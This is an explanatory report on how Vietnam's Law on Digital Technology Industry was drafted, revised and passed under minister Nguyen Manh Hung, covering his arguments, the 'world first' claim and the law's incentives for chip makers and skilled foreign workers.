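# Nguyen Manh Hung and the drafting of Vietnam's Law on Digital Technology Industry

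## How did Hung's ministry draft the law, and how did it pass?

Nguyen Manh Hung's ministry drafted Vietnam's Law on Digital Technology Industry, No. 71/2025/QH15, which sets rules and incentives for businesses that make hardware, software and digital content or provide digital services. The law has chapters on semiconductors, artificial intelligence and digital assets, such as crypto tokens. The National Assembly, Vietnam's single-chamber parliament, passed it on 14 June 2025. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, but three articles applied from 1 July 2025.

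Hung began work on the bill as Minister of Information and Communications and changed ministries while it was before the Assembly. On 18 February 2025, the Assembly approved a new government structure in the morning and voted on ministers in the afternoon, according to *Nguyen Manh Hung appointed Minister of Science and Technology* (2025), by Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology. Hung became head that day of a new Ministry of Science and Technology, which combined his own ministry with the older one of that name. Huynh Thanh Dat, who had run the older ministry, had moved to a Party propaganda post the day before. The merger reduced the number of departments from 42 to 26 and moved oversight of media and publishing to the culture ministry. Hung kept responsibility for the digital industry and the bill.

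Nguyen Manh Hung left office in April 2026, in what looks like an ordinary change of term. On 8 April, the new 16th National Assembly approved the ministers for the 2026 to 2031 government in a single resolution, according to *Vietnam's National Assembly approves Le Manh Hung as Minister* (Vietnam's Ministry of Industry and Trade, 2026). Vu Hai Quan, who had been the permanent deputy minister of science and technology, became the minister, according to *Biography of Minister of Science and Technology Vu Hai Quan* (Vietnam Journal of Science and Technology, 2026). Hung handed over to him on 9 April after nearly eight years as a minister across two ministries, according to *Transfer of responsibilities for the Minister of Science and Technology* (Hoang, 2026). By then Hung was a former member of the Party's Central Committee.

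### How a Vietnamese bill travels

A government bill in Vietnam starts in a ministry, which assembles a dossier with the policies it wants, an assessment of their effects and an outline of the law. Once the proposal is on the legislative programme, the ministry writes a full text, publishes it for comment and sends the result to the Government (the Prime Minister and cabinet), which submits the bill to the Assembly in its own name. The bill is then reviewed by a specialist committee of the Assembly and by the Standing Committee, the permanent body that examines bills before and between full sessions. The full Assembly usually debates a bill of this size at one session and votes on it at a later one, and the text can change a great deal in the months between. "Hung's law" is shorthand, because although his ministry wrote the bill, two deputy prime ministers spoke for it at important moments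 and an Assembly committee heavily redrafted it.

The bill would also replace part of the 2006 IT Law (Law on Information Technology, No. 67/2006/QH11). Hung told deputies in November 2024 that the older law had three main parts: network information security, the development of the IT industry, and the use of IT in e-government. Phạm reported the plan for each part in *Vietnam must be in the leading group in digital technology*. The Assembly had already moved security into a separate law in 2015, and the new bill would take over the industry part. Hung expected a further law to take over e-government, at which point the 2006 IT Law might cease to exist.

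### From the dossier to the Government's bill

Hung's ministry began with the policy dossier and outline, then released a full draft for public consultation in mid-2024. Like other Vietnamese draft laws, it already carried the National Assembly's letterhead, along with the law's Vietnamese title, *Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số*.

The consultation draft was ambitious and in places quite interventionist. It provided for a five-year development programme with annual plans, and for a national brand for the industry, with criteria and a logo. It also created a category of "essential" products and services, separate from the "key" ones that the state wanted to promote. A product could count as essential if it was a main component of a nationally important information system or a telecom core network, if it was a platform that had many users and stored data on Vietnamese citizens, or if it was of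 strategic national importance. A company that owned such a product would have needed state approval to sell or export it to a foreign partner, or to sell a foreign partner 25% or more of its charter capital. Foreign investors could not have held more than 49% of that capital.

Draft 4.0 went to the Government in August 2024. Its opening article, in the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2024), shows that the drafters were still deciding which products the law would exclude. The consultation draft had excluded products and services "for the purpose of" defence, security and state cryptography. Draft 4.0 narrowed this to products specialised for those uses. The September bill returned to a looser phrase, products "serving" defence and security, and by April 2025 the exclusion covered only activities with no other purpose. If a company sells the same network equipment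 to the army and to the public, someone could argue under the looser versions that the equipment falls outside the law and its incentives, but the April version clearly covers it.

Draft 5.0 became the Government's bill. The Government submitted it to the Assembly on 25 September 2024 under No. 492/TTr-CP.

### The Standing Committee and the first full session

Hung presented the bill to the Standing Committee on 8 October. It then had 73 articles in 8 chapters, according to Việt Nam Hội Nhập's *Vietnam to boost digital tech sector with new law* (2024). He said its main purpose was to make the digital technology industry a major sector of the economy. Le Quang Huy, who chaired the Assembly's Committee for Science, Technology and Environment, replied that his committee broadly agreed with the bill but wanted the Government to clarify how it related to the 2006 IT Law. The committee also asked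 for exceptional incentives for semiconductors and wanted foreign investors encouraged to train local staff and transfer technology. Some people already wanted a separate law on AI, but the committee preferred to keep AI in this bill for the time being.

The Standing Committee set out its own demands in a written conclusion, No. 1004. The main ones were that the bill should not overlap with other laws or breach Vietnam's international commitments, and that it should be selective in giving incentives and limit the risks of AI. The demand about international commitments may have been aimed at the 49% ceiling, since trade agreements often restrict caps on foreign ownership. This is a guess, but the "essential" category does seem to have faded after the autumn. The Government's September bill still named essential products among its policy aims. The committee's later rewrite of those aims dropped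 them, and the April 2025 draft has an article on products "restricted from transfer" where one on essential products might have been.

Deputy Prime Minister Le Thanh Long, not Hung, presented the bill to the full Assembly on 23 November, VietNamNet reported. The bill had not yet been shortened and still had 73 articles in 8 chapters. Huy spoke again for the reviewing committee and asked for more on AI risk, including ethical principles, and for a way for Vietnamese companies to use state data in AI research. He also wanted budget money for research, directed at state-owned enterprises able to develop national priority products.

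Hung answered deputies a week later, on 30 November, the last day of the session. He discussed the history of the 2006 IT Law and explained that, on subjects still changing, the new law would state general principles and leave the detail to government decrees. Phạm reported that the draft took this approach to AI and digital assets. The approach keeps the statute short and easy to adjust, but it also meant that deputies were voting on some subjects before anyone had written the rules companies would follow.

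### The redraft of early 2025

Between the two sessions, on 22 December 2024, the Party's Politburo issued Resolution 57, a strategy for science, technology, innovation and digital transformation, and deputies began to judge the bill against it. Việt Nam News' *Lawmakers push for bold digital reforms to boost Việt Nam's tech industry* (2025) describes a meeting on 24 March 2025 at which Tran Van Khai, a deputy from Ha Nam province, said the list of banned activities was too broad. He also objected that the bill treated data as a technical matter to manage, without provisions for open data or a data market, and that it offered foreign specialists neither tax relief nor an easier route to residence. Another deputy, Pham Trong Nghia of Lang Son, wanted the drafters to compare what the bill offered skilled workers with what other Southeast Asian countries offered.

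Hung, now Minister of Science and Technology, spoke at this 2025 meeting too, according to a photo caption in Việt Nam News. The article quotes only deputies and the Assembly's chairman, Tran Thanh Man, so it doesn't establish what Hung argued.

Man told the meeting that new laws should be concise and should delegate more authority, and the redraft moved in that direction. An official table, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Bảng so sánh dự thảo Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số*, sets the Government's bill of September 2024 beside the version that Huy's committee then sent to the Standing Committee. Much of the shrinkage came from folding whole sections into single articles:

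| Subject | Government's bill, September 2024 | Committee's redraft, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State management of the industry | Chapter VII (Articles 69 and 70) | Article 6 |
| International cooperation | Section 8 (Articles 29 and 30) | Article 7 |
| Development programme | Section 13 (Articles 42 and 43) | Article 8 |
| Standards and certification | Section 5 (Articles 20 and 21) | Article 9 |

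The number of articles fell partly because the drafters combined material rather than cutting it. The new article on state management still lists eight kinds of government task, from statistics to licensing, and the one on the development programme lists twelve items.

The committee also made more substantial changes. The Government's bill had defined digital technology by listing examples, such as AI, big data, cloud computing and virtual reality. The committee instead defined it by its functions, which are to produce, transmit, collect, process, store and exchange digital data, and to digitise the real world. This definition does not need amending each time a new technology appears. The redraft also stated that the law applied to both foreign and domestic organisations and individuals.

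The clause on conflicts with other laws bears directly on the Standing Committee's demand for no overlap. Under the Government's bill, the new law would have prevailed over any other law or Assembly resolution on the same matter, unless a later one expressly provided otherwise. The committee narrowed the main rule to laws and resolutions that already existed when the new law took effect. By 29 April 2025, the drafters had reached version 5.9, which no longer contained the article.

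The committee's redraft also added definitions of blockchain and distributed ledgers (shared records that many parties keep in sync), but the draft of 29 April defined neither term. That draft had 57 articles in 7 chapters, while the law as passed has 51 articles in 6 chapters.

### What happened to controlled testing

The last chapter to disappear covered controlled testing, often called a regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, the state lets a company offer, under supervision, a new product or service that existing rules forbid or do not cover, and frees the participants from some liability if things go wrong.

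Chapter 4 of the bill that Hung presented in October 2024 was devoted to controlled testing. It set out principles for trials, rules on who could authorise them, and exemptions from responsibility. The bill offered the scheme for products of "digital convergence", by which it meant combinations of digital technologies with one another or with the products of another industry. A medical scanner with built-in diagnostic software would presumably qualify, but new software that didn't involve such a combination might not.

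Huy's committee objected to this limit in November and asked for the scheme to cover digital technology products and services in general, VietNamNet reported. It wanted restrictions on trials to protect markets and consumers. It also wanted the exemption to cover civil, administrative and criminal liability, both during a trial and in the activities that followed.

The committee's own redraft did not fully meet the first request. The definition in the National Assembly of Vietnam's table lets a state body permit a trial within limits of space, time, scale and participants, but the item tested must still be a product of convergence. Khai made the same complaint in March 2025. He wanted the scheme to cover every new digital product or service that no existing law governed, with quicker approval, and he wanted the Government to be able to allow experimental technologies temporarily before the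 legislature had formally reviewed them.

By 29 April the chapter had a broader title, which referred to products and services "applying digital technology". The definition had barely changed and still required a new product formed by convergence, integration or combination, so the critics had gained little beyond the title. The chapter now had four articles, which covered the mechanism, the protection of users, the rights and duties of those involved, and the exclusion of liability.

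The chapter was then dropped altogether. On the afternoon of 9 May, the full Assembly debated the bill again, focusing on the points on which opinions still differed (Thanh Duy, 2025, *National Assembly delegates from Nghe An discuss the draft Law*). Deputy Prime Minister Nguyen Chi Dung answered for the Government. He could now point to five-year visas, work permit exemptions and income tax breaks for specialists, which met at least part of Khai's complaint about talent. Dung also described the testing scheme as an established part of the bill. But according to VietNamNet's account of the speech, he added that, for legal consistency, the Government had told Hung's Ministry of Science and Technology to study whether the scheme could go into the separate Law on Science, Technology and Innovation, with detailed rules for each sector.

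Five weeks later the Assembly passed the law without a chapter on testing. Only Article 8 still covers the subject, and it refers to other legislation, so a company has to look there for the terms of a trial. The removal fits the Standing Committee's request to avoid overlap, since two statutes with separate trial rules would have been an obvious case of it. It also reduced the law from seven chapters to six and accounts for three of the six articles cut between April and June.

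### The vote

On 14 June Huy, not Hung, presented the report on the final revisions. The Assembly then adopted the law by 441 votes out of 445, according to VietnamPlus' *Law on Digital Technology Industry, amended Law on Chemicals adopted*. Other reports put support at about 92%. Both figures are right because they use different denominators. Official accounts of Assembly votes often give the result both as a share of the deputies present and as a share of all deputies. For example, when the next Assembly approved its ministers in April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Trade reported the 481 votes in favour as 100% of those present and 96.20% of the total.

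In June 2025, 441 of the 445 deputies present (99.1%) voted for the law. If those votes were also about 92% of the whole Assembly, it had roughly 479 members at the time and some 34 were absent, so absences account for nearly all of the gap between 92% and 100%. The published count does not show whether the other four deputies present voted against or abstained. The margin is a poor guide to how contested the bill had been over the previous eight months, because the revised Law on Chemicals, which the Assembly passed the same day, got 442 votes out of 445.

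## What case did Hung make, and was the law a world first?

Hung made much of his public case for the law in his two speeches of autumn 2024. In October he spoke to the Standing Committee, mainly about companies and what they should be making. In November he argued to the full Assembly that digital technology was different in kind from information technology, which would be a reason to give it a separate law.

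### From assembly to design

Vietnam exports a lot of electronics, but foreign companies own many of the factories. Samsung, for example, assembles phones there on a huge scale. Vietnamese software firms do a lot of outsourcing work, writing code to foreign clients' specifications. In both cases Vietnamese workers earn wages, but much of the profit from the design goes abroad.

Hung wanted the law to help change this. Việt Nam Hội Nhập reported that he told the Standing Committee the industry, and Vietnamese firms in particular, should move gradually from assembly and outsourcing to creating, designing, integrating and producing technology, and to mastering core technologies in Vietnam. A stronger industry would help build digital government and drive the wider digital economy. Hung had promoted this idea since 2019 under the slogan "Make in Vietnam", which uses "make" rather than "made"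 to stress design over assembly. After the vote, VietNamNet (2025) wrote that the law turned the slogan into legal policy.

He also presented the bill as a way to fix gaps and outdated terms in the existing rules on the IT industry. For instance, it replaced "microchip industry" with "semiconductor industry" to cover all semiconductor work.

This is probably the most solid part of Hung's case, but it is an argument for better industrial policy, which doesn't require a new statute. The Assembly could have amended the 2006 IT Law to add incentives and newer terms. The official targets are also a poor guide to whether firms are making the shift. One is to have 150,000 digital technology businesses by 2035, according to *Lawmakers approve Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025) on the Government's news portal, VGP, and another is for the industry to grow two to three times as fast as GDP,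 according to VietNamNet. But 150,000 small firms writing code for foreign clients would meet the first target, and a boom in phone assembly might meet the second.

### A new productive force

In November Hung told deputies that digital technology was a "new productive force" that opened a digital era. The phrase comes from Marxist theory, in which the productive forces are people's labour and skills and the tools and materials they use. According to the theory, when these forces develop far enough, a society's economic and legal institutions have to change to fit them. In Vietnam, calling something a new productive force is therefore an argument for new laws. Deputies would have recognised the language, because To Lam, the Party's general secretary, had used it in an article on digital transformation that September.

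Hung then linked the bill to Vietnam's main long-term goal of becoming a developed, high-income socialist country, which he said required being in the leading group in digital technology and the digital industry. Phạm reported no evidence from Hung for this claim, and it is too strong as a general rule. Chile is a high-income country without being a leader in digital technology, although it has a lot of copper. Vietnam depends much more on factory exports, and its low wages become less of an advantage as it gets richer, so a weaker version of the argument is reasonable: Vietnam needs some higher-value industry, and digital technology is an obvious candidate.

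Hung argued for a short statute with detailed decrees, saying that the state's management of a new field should keep pace with the field and also help to create it. Three weeks later, Resolution 57 similarly called on policymakers to allow new technologies through controlled pilots instead of banning them because they are hard to regulate, Việt Nam News reported.

Hung wanted the law itself to cover semiconductors in more detail. He pointed out that the Prime Minister had already issued a national strategy treating chips as a core technology, and said the bill had a separate chapter with support policies and national security provisions. Because the Government had already decided what it wanted in this area, there was less reason to wait for decrees.

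### Does digital technology differ from information technology?

Hung argued for treating digital technology separately because it processes data, while information technology processes information. He said that processing information mostly automates existing work and creates no new value, but processing data can find value that nobody had before. He added that the era of information technology had no means of digitising the real world, no Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and network connections) and no cheap way to store and process large amounts of data. He called data a new resource and a new input to production, like land.

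Hung's distinction would class a hospital's billing program, for example, as information technology, because it does what a clerk used to do, only faster. If the same hospital trained a model on a million scans, that model would count as digital technology, because it may pick up an early sign of disease that no doctor had noticed.

The distinction clearly has some merit, but it doesn't hold up well as Hung stated it. In ordinary technical usage, data are raw records and information is what people get by interpreting them, so computers have always processed data. Companies in the 1960s called the business "electronic data processing". Automation also creates value, since a factory that makes the same goods with half the labour frees the other half for something else. Firms were also finding new value in data long before the digital era as Hung described it. Banks used statistical credit scores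 for decades before 2006, and retailers searched their sales records for patterns in the 1990s.

The cost and scale of computing did change. Amazon began renting out online storage in 2006, the same year Vietnam passed its IT Law, and over the next decade small companies became able to afford computing that only large ones could buy before. This supports Hung's claim that the 2006 IT Law came from a different time, but it doesn't show that the law was about a different technology.

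The legal definitions are closer than the speech suggests. In the 2006 IT Law, the Assembly defined information technology as the methods and tools used to produce, transmit, collect, process, store and exchange digital information. The committee's 2025 definition of digital technology uses the same six verbs in the same order, but replaces "information" with "data" and adds the digitisation of the real world. The addition matters for technologies such as sensors and digital models of factories.

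Article 3 of the law as passed goes further in this direction by defining the digital technology industry as the next step in the development of the IT industry. Hung had similarly opened his explanation in November by calling digital technology the next development of information technology, though a revolutionary one, before distinguishing information from data.

If the scope of the two laws had depended on Hung's distinction, a company that sells payroll software would have needed to know whether it processes information or data, and there is no good answer. Lawmakers were already worried about overlap. The new law avoids the question by treating the new industry as the successor to the old one and annulling the provisions on the old one. But this also counts against a strict reading of the speech, because if the two industries were really different, Vietnam would have had a reason to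 keep rules for both.

The comparison with land raised a different problem, because it might lead people to expect a law to set out who can use data and how they can trade it, which Khai found missing from the bill. Land is also an awkward model for such rules, because two farmers can't plough the same field at once but any number of companies can use copies of the same data. Hung's idea still appeared in the official account of the law. VietNamNet reported after the June press conference that the law recognises digital data as a critical resource and a material for production.

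### What became of the three-way split?

Hung told deputies that dividing the 2006 IT Law into three laws would give each area room to develop, and that other countries did the same. The plan also let him address overlap, since each new law would replace part of the old one.

The Digital Technology Industry Law carried out only its part of this. Article 49 annulled parts of the 2006 IT Law and left the rest in force. From January 2026, officials and companies therefore had to work with the new law on industry and what remained of the old one on other subjects, including e-government.

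In December 2025, while Hung was still minister, the Assembly passed a Law on Digital Transformation, which took effect on 1 July 2026. It has 48 articles in 8 chapters and covers much more than the e-government law Hung had described, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Une loi pour bâtir la nation numérique au Vietnam* (2026). It sets principles for designing digital systems so that public services can anticipate citizens' needs. It also covers the digital economy, digital society and infrastructure, and reserves at least 1% of the annual state budget for digital transformation. Agencies can also get money to develop and test systems that are not yet on the market.

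The reason for the new law is a little awkward for Hung's plan, because he had argued that splitting the old law would help each area develop. Le Courrier du Vietnam explained that the existing laws on electronic transactions, telecommunications and the digital technology industry were fragmented and lacked a common vision. The new framework law harmonises them, gives officials one set of definitions and creates a national mechanism for problems that span several laws. The Assembly passed it only six months after voting on the industry law.

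The split can still be reasonable. Separate laws can work well under a common framework, and a law on chip factories has little to do with one on online public services. But lawmakers were right that the boundaries between the laws would need attention. The Assembly moved the security part again by merging the 2015 security law with a 2018 law on cybersecurity, and the combined law also took effect on 1 July 2026.

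It is less clear whether the 2006 IT Law has ceased to exist, as Hung thought it might. Le Courrier du Vietnam omits it from its examples of laws that the new framework connects, but that doesn't prove it was repealed.

### First country, or in the first group?

Hung's own claim was fairly careful. He said in November 2024 that if the Assembly passed the bill at its next session, Vietnam would be among the first countries with a separate law on the digital industry. This fits with his remark that other countries also divided their laws in this way.

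The claim had grown by the day of the vote, 14 June 2025, when VGP reported that Vietnam had become the first country in the world to enact a standalone law specifically on the digital technology industry. VGP attributed this to the Ministry of Science and Technology. A day later, Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam pioneers world's first dedicated law on digital technology industry* (2025) stated it as fact, without attribution, and described the law as "focused solely" on the sector. On 16 June the ministry's English website repeated the claim in *National Assembly adopts Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025), which it credits to Vietnam Investment Review's website. All three reports probably got the claim from the ministry, which drafted the law, and none of them names any foreign laws that anyone had checked.

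None of them quotes Hung either. He led the ministry and may well have agreed with its stronger wording, but the claim that the law was the first should be attributed to the ministry, and the phrase "in the first group" to Hung.

The ministry held a press conference on 27 June, where Nguyen Khac Lich, the head of its IT industry department, called the law a historic milestone. VietNamNet's report of the event made a milder claim on a different subject, that Vietnam was one of the first countries to legislate detailed regulations for AI and digital assets. "One of the first" is loose enough to defend, but "detailed" is harder to reconcile with Hung's explanation that the law would give general principles on both subjects. The European Union had already passed a regulation on crypto assets in 2023 and one on AI in 2024, each with more than twice as many articles as the whole Vietnamese law.

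South Korea is the hardest case for the ministry's claim. In 2009 it passed an Information and Communications Technology Industry Promotion Act, which covers businesses that make or distribute ICT products or provide related services. Under the act, the government draws up plans for the industry and runs a promotion agency and a fund. The act's purpose is very close to that of the Vietnamese law, which came 16 years later. South Korea also has separate laws on electronic government and on protecting information on networks, so it already had roughly the arrangement Hung recommended. Its first law to promote software dates from 1987.

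Japan started even earlier, with a temporary law in 1957 to promote its electronics industry. In 1970 it passed a law on information processing, which it still uses. By Hung's distinction, a law on information processing belongs to the previous era, but the Japanese parliament amended this one in the spring of 2025, a few weeks before the vote in Hanoi, so that the state could support the production of advanced chips.

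China is a better case for the ministry. Its central government has mostly supported software and chips through policy documents, starting with a set of tax breaks in 2000, rather than through a national statute on the digital industry. Shenzhen adopted regulations to promote the "digital economy industry" in 2022. Their title is perhaps the closest match to the Vietnamese law's, but they apply to only one city.

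Vietnam's law is the first only if a "standalone" law must be a national statute and must cover the "digital technology" industry under that name, which excludes laws on ICT, software or electronics. The first condition is reasonable. The second depends heavily on Hung's distinction between information and data, because the South Korean act covers a different industry only if information technology and digital technology are really different. Article 3 makes this hard to maintain. If the digital technology industry is the next step of the IT industry, then South Korea passed a standalone law for the same industry at an earlier step.

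The ministry could have made a more interesting claim, that no other country had combined incentives for technology firms, a chapter on semiconductors, rules for AI and a legal definition of digital assets in one statute. That may well be true, and none of the South Korean, Japanese or Chinese examples combines all four. But a statute with that range is nearly the opposite of a law "focused solely" on one industry, and Vietnam soon ended the combination by giving AI a separate law.

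## What does the law offer chip makers and other technology firms?

The law offers technology firms many benefits but grants only some of them directly. The direct benefits go mainly to skilled workers, because the Assembly changed their tax and work permit rules in the law itself. Most of the benefits for companies are set out in other laws. Article 28, for example, provides for incentives "as prescribed by investment, tax, land laws", so a company has to check those laws to find out what it will get.

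### Benefits for skilled workers

Article 49 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025) exempts the salaries of "high-quality" digital technology personnel from income tax for five years. The exemption covers pay for digital technology work in a concentrated digital technology zone, for projects that research, develop or produce key products, chips or AI systems, and for training people for the industry. Article 49 also exempts foreigners in this group from needing a work permit by adding them to the list in Article 154 of the Labour Code. Article 19 gives these foreigners, their spouses and their children under 18 five-year residence cards.

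Vietnamese citizens in the group get a different benefit. A state agency can hire them without the civil service examination and make them managers without the usual years of service, but it does not have to.

The law left the Government to decide who counts as high-quality personnel, and the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 353/2025/ND-CP measures to implement Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025) set the criteria on 31 December 2025. A Vietnamese employee qualifies by earning at least five times the country's GDP per head, averaged over two years, which is roughly VND 50 million (US$2,000) a month. A foreigner working in a developed country has to earn three times that country's GDP per head, and a foreigner working anywhere else five times. People can also qualify in other ways, such as by running a digital technology company with revenue of VND 26 trillion (US$1 billion) or having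 published one article in a top-quartile journal in the past five years.

These tests have some odd results. Singapore's GDP per head is around US$90,000, so a chip engineer there needs about US$270,000 a year, which few engineers earn, but a junior researcher in digital technology qualifies with one good paper. The engineer might qualify more easily by moving to Vietnam first, because the decree compares income with GDP per head in the country where the person works, and five times Vietnam's is only about US$25,000. It's unclear whether officials would accept this.

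The Assembly (Quốc hội in Vietnamese) has already rewritten the tax exemption once. Article 49 added it to the 2007 income tax law and counted the five years from the person's first contract with a Vietnamese employer. In December 2025 the Assembly passed a new income tax law. Quốc hội's *Luật Thuế thu nhập cá nhân* (2025) keeps the five years and the same kinds of work, but no longer specifies when the period starts. For an engineer who signed a first Vietnamese contract in 2022, the exemption would run out in 2027 under the old wording, but the engineer could argue for five full years under the new one. The start date now depends on Decree 253/2026, which the Government issued on 30 June 2026 to implement the new tax law, according to PwC's *Decree guiding the implementation of 2025 Personal Income Tax Law* (2026).

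There was no gap between the two versions. The new law took effect on 1 July 2026, but its rules on residents' salaries cover the whole 2026 tax year, as LuatVietnam's *5-Year PIT exemption for high-quality digital technology industry human resources* explains. The Assembly amended the tax law again in April 2026, and the consolidated text, Quốc hội's *Luật Thuế thu nhập cá nhân* (2026), still includes the exemption.

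### Tiers of incentives for companies

Article 28 makes all production of digital technology products and services a sector with investment incentives. It then lists a narrower group: key products and services, software, AI systems, chips and AI data centres. The Assembly almost certainly meant this second group to get the higher grade of "special" investment incentives, which Articles 21 and 29 give to digital infrastructure and start-ups. One English translation describes both groups in identical words, but that would make the second group redundant. Projects for key products, chips and large AI data centres can also get further tax and land incentives, priority at customs and cash towards buildings and machinery.

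The Minister of Science and Technology draws up the list of "key" products. Under Article 14, a product needs to meet only one of three tests: high domestic demand and high added value, global demand and export potential, or a breakthrough role in a major national digital task. Most successful products would pass at least one, so whether the incentives are as selective as lawmakers demanded depends mainly on which products the minister lists.

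The main tax rates are in the corporate income tax law, which the Assembly passed on the same day as the Law on Digital Technology Industry. The standard rate is 20%. A favoured new project usually gets a 10% rate for 15 years, with no tax for the first four profitable years and half the tax due for up to nine years after that. Five other laws amended the corporate tax law in 2025 and a sixth did so in April 2026, so a company would need to check the current text.

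The investment law can add longer tax breaks for very large projects. Under the 2020 version, which was in force when deputies voted, projects typically needed capital of at least VND 30 trillion (about US$1.2 billion), with VND 10 trillion of it spent within three years. The Assembly replaced that law in December 2025. Article 28 doesn't make clear whether a small chip project can get the longer breaks too.

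Decree 353 adds almost nothing on incentives for companies. Its article on the subject refers back to Article 28 of the law, which in turn refers to the tax, land and investment laws. Hung had defended a short statute on the grounds that decrees would supply the detail. The Government did supply it for skilled workers, with income thresholds and university rankings.

Article 24 also gives concentrated digital technology zones the investment incentives of areas with "extremely disadvantaged" social and economic conditions, so an office park in Hanoi can get the same incentives as a poor mountain district. Projects in the zones can pay reduced land charges or none, and the state can help the developer pay for roads, power and water. Article 22 lets a province approve an investor for a project in a zone without a land auction or a tender, which is quick but removes a check on favouritism.

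Article 29 covers start-ups. Besides the special investment incentives, they can get money for training, hiring, research, pilot production, advice and buying technology.

### Could the incentives break trade rules?

World Trade Organization rules forbid subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods. The "export potential" test in Article 14 seems uncomfortably close to requiring exports, though I don't want to overstate the risk.

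But a product can qualify under either of the other tests, and "potential" does not oblige anyone to export. A complaint would therefore probably need evidence of how the minister chose the products.

Public purchasing is a more likely source of trouble. Nguyen Khac Lich, the ministry's head of IT industry, said after the vote that the law would give priority to Vietnamese technology in public projects, according to VietNamNet. Vietnam has opened part of its government purchasing to foreign bidders in trade agreements, including one with the EU. But Article 31 gives an advantage in tenders to products that meet the ministry's rules, without mentioning where they come from, so any conflict with those agreements would depend on the ministry's rules.

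The law firm Rahmat Lim (2025) reads the law as treating foreign-invested companies equally on investment incentives. The official account in VGP's *Gov't approves plan to implement Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025) differs slightly, saying that these companies can get several years of reduced corporate tax if they transfer technology and work with local firms. Article 28 contains no such condition.

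### What chip makers get

The law defines the semiconductor industry as the research, design, production, packaging and testing of semiconductor products, plus the making of equipment for these activities. Article 38 adds raw materials. Packaging means enclosing a finished chip and connecting it electrically to other components, and it is the part of the industry where Vietnam already has large foreign factories, such as Intel's.

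Articles 36 and 37 mostly set goals for the chip industry, namely chips suited to particular sectors, growth in step with the electronics industry, enough trained people and foreign investment. They also require the ministry to draft a strategy for the Prime Minister to issue. Vietnam already had a chip strategy, Strategy 1018, from September 2024. Việt Nam News' *High-quality workforce key to Việt Nam’s semiconductor ambitions* describes work on that strategy and on Programme 1017, a training scheme from the same month. The strategy's aims for 2030 include at least 100 chip design companies, one small chip factory and ten packaging and testing plants.

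Under Articles 39 and 40, chip designers can get money for training, research, trial production, equipment and new technology. The money can come from a province or from the national sources in Article 11, which include the science budget and investment support funds. A packaging plant's grant for its building and machinery, under Article 28, can come only from the province. This difference fits Hung's aim of moving beyond assembly.

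Article 39 also lets chip factories import used production lines that meet the ministry's criteria. This could be very valuable, because Vietnam generally restricts imports of machinery more than ten years old, and many factories make simpler chips profitably on much older equipment. The company must prove that its equipment meets the criteria and is responsible for the accuracy of the information it gives officials.

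Article 40 extends most of the chip incentives to companies that supply materials and components directly to a chip production, packaging or testing project. A company that makes metal frames for a packaging plant would qualify, but the mill that sells copper to that company would not unless it also sold to the plant. Electronics manufacturers that meet the ministry's criteria can also get corporate tax incentives, which should help create local customers for the chips.

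Article 40 also covers deliveries between factories in Vietnam. A foreign company may own chips packaged at one factory and want them delivered to a phone factory nearby. Customs law can treat the delivery as an on-the-spot export and import, so the chips don't have to leave the country. The article applies this procedure to chip and electronics factories and provides that the foreign owner should not pay tax twice on the income.

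### Why the provinces control much of the money

Under Article 28, the cash for factories comes from local budgets. Provincial People's Councils, the elected local assemblies, approve those budgets and therefore decide who qualifies, what the money covers and how much to pay. Articles 18, 29, 39 and 40 give them similar powers over support for hiring, start-ups, chip design and suppliers.

Letting provinces set the rules has a clear advantage, since a province that wants a chip plant knows its own land, power supply and finances better than a ministry does. But Vietnam has 34 provinces and province-level cities, so a company may face as many as 34 sets of rules, and some places may have none. Rich provinces can also outbid poor ones. The Assembly put no ceiling on the grants in Article 28, which makes their total cost hard to estimate.

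Cash support matters more than it used to because of the global minimum tax. Since 2024 Vietnam has charged a top-up tax on multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million if their effective tax rate in the country is below 15%, after an allowance for wages and physical assets. A large foreign chip maker may therefore have to pay back part of what it saves from a tax holiday. The Government set up a national Investment Support Fund in December 2024 partly to compensate such companies, but it aimed the fund at big projects. A chip project initially needed capital of at least VND 6 trillion or annual revenue of at least VND 10 trillion to qualify for help with its running costs.

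Article 50 settles conflicts between these schemes. The law prevails over other laws and Assembly resolutions on the same matter, unless another legal document offers better terms, in which case the company or person gets the most favourable incentive. The draft of April 2025 had no clause on conflicts, but the final law restored it with this exception. Da Nang and Ho Chi Minh City, for example, have their own special Assembly resolutions, and a chip company there could use those terms if they were better. The 2025 High Technology Law, in force since July 2026, may also offer better terms, and EY's *Cập nhật một số nội dung về ưu đãi thuế* (2026) sets out its tax incentives.

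The rule covers only benefits that a law or council has adopted, so a province with no grant scheme has no grant terms to compare. Article 50 also leaves unclear whether a company can combine the best parts of two schemes or must choose one.

### An example: a packaging plant and its engineer

Suppose a company builds a chip-packaging plant for VND 2 trillion (about US$77 million, at VND 26,000 to the dollar) in a concentrated digital technology zone. It makes a taxable profit of VND 200 billion a year from its first year. At the standard 20% rate it would pay VND 600 billion in tax over 15 years.

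With the usual package, the plant pays no tax for four years, VND 10 billion a year for the next nine and VND 20 billion a year for the last two. The total is VND 130 billion, which is VND 470 billion (about US$18 million) less than it would pay without the package. The top-up tax might reduce the saving if the plant belongs to a large multinational.

The plant hires a Malaysian engineer at VND 200 million a month. Leaving aside insurance contributions and dependants, the engineer can deduct VND 15.5 million, which leaves VND 184.5 million of taxable income. Under the rates in the new income tax law, the monthly tax would be about VND 50 million. The exemption saves the engineer about VND 600 million a year, or about VND 3 billion (US$115,000) over five years.

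To get it, the engineer must first pass the income test. If Malaysia's GDP per head is about US$13,000, the engineer must have earned an average of at least US$65,000 a year there over the past two years.

| Benefit | What it still depends on |
|---|---|
| Engineer's residence card and freedom from a work permit | Proof that the engineer meets Decree 353's criteria |
| Engineer's income tax exemption | The same proof, and qualifying work |
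| Plant's lower corporate tax | The conditions in the corporate tax law |
| Import of a used packaging line | Proof that it meets the ministry's criteria |
| Cash for the building and machinery | A provincial scheme, money in the budget and approval |

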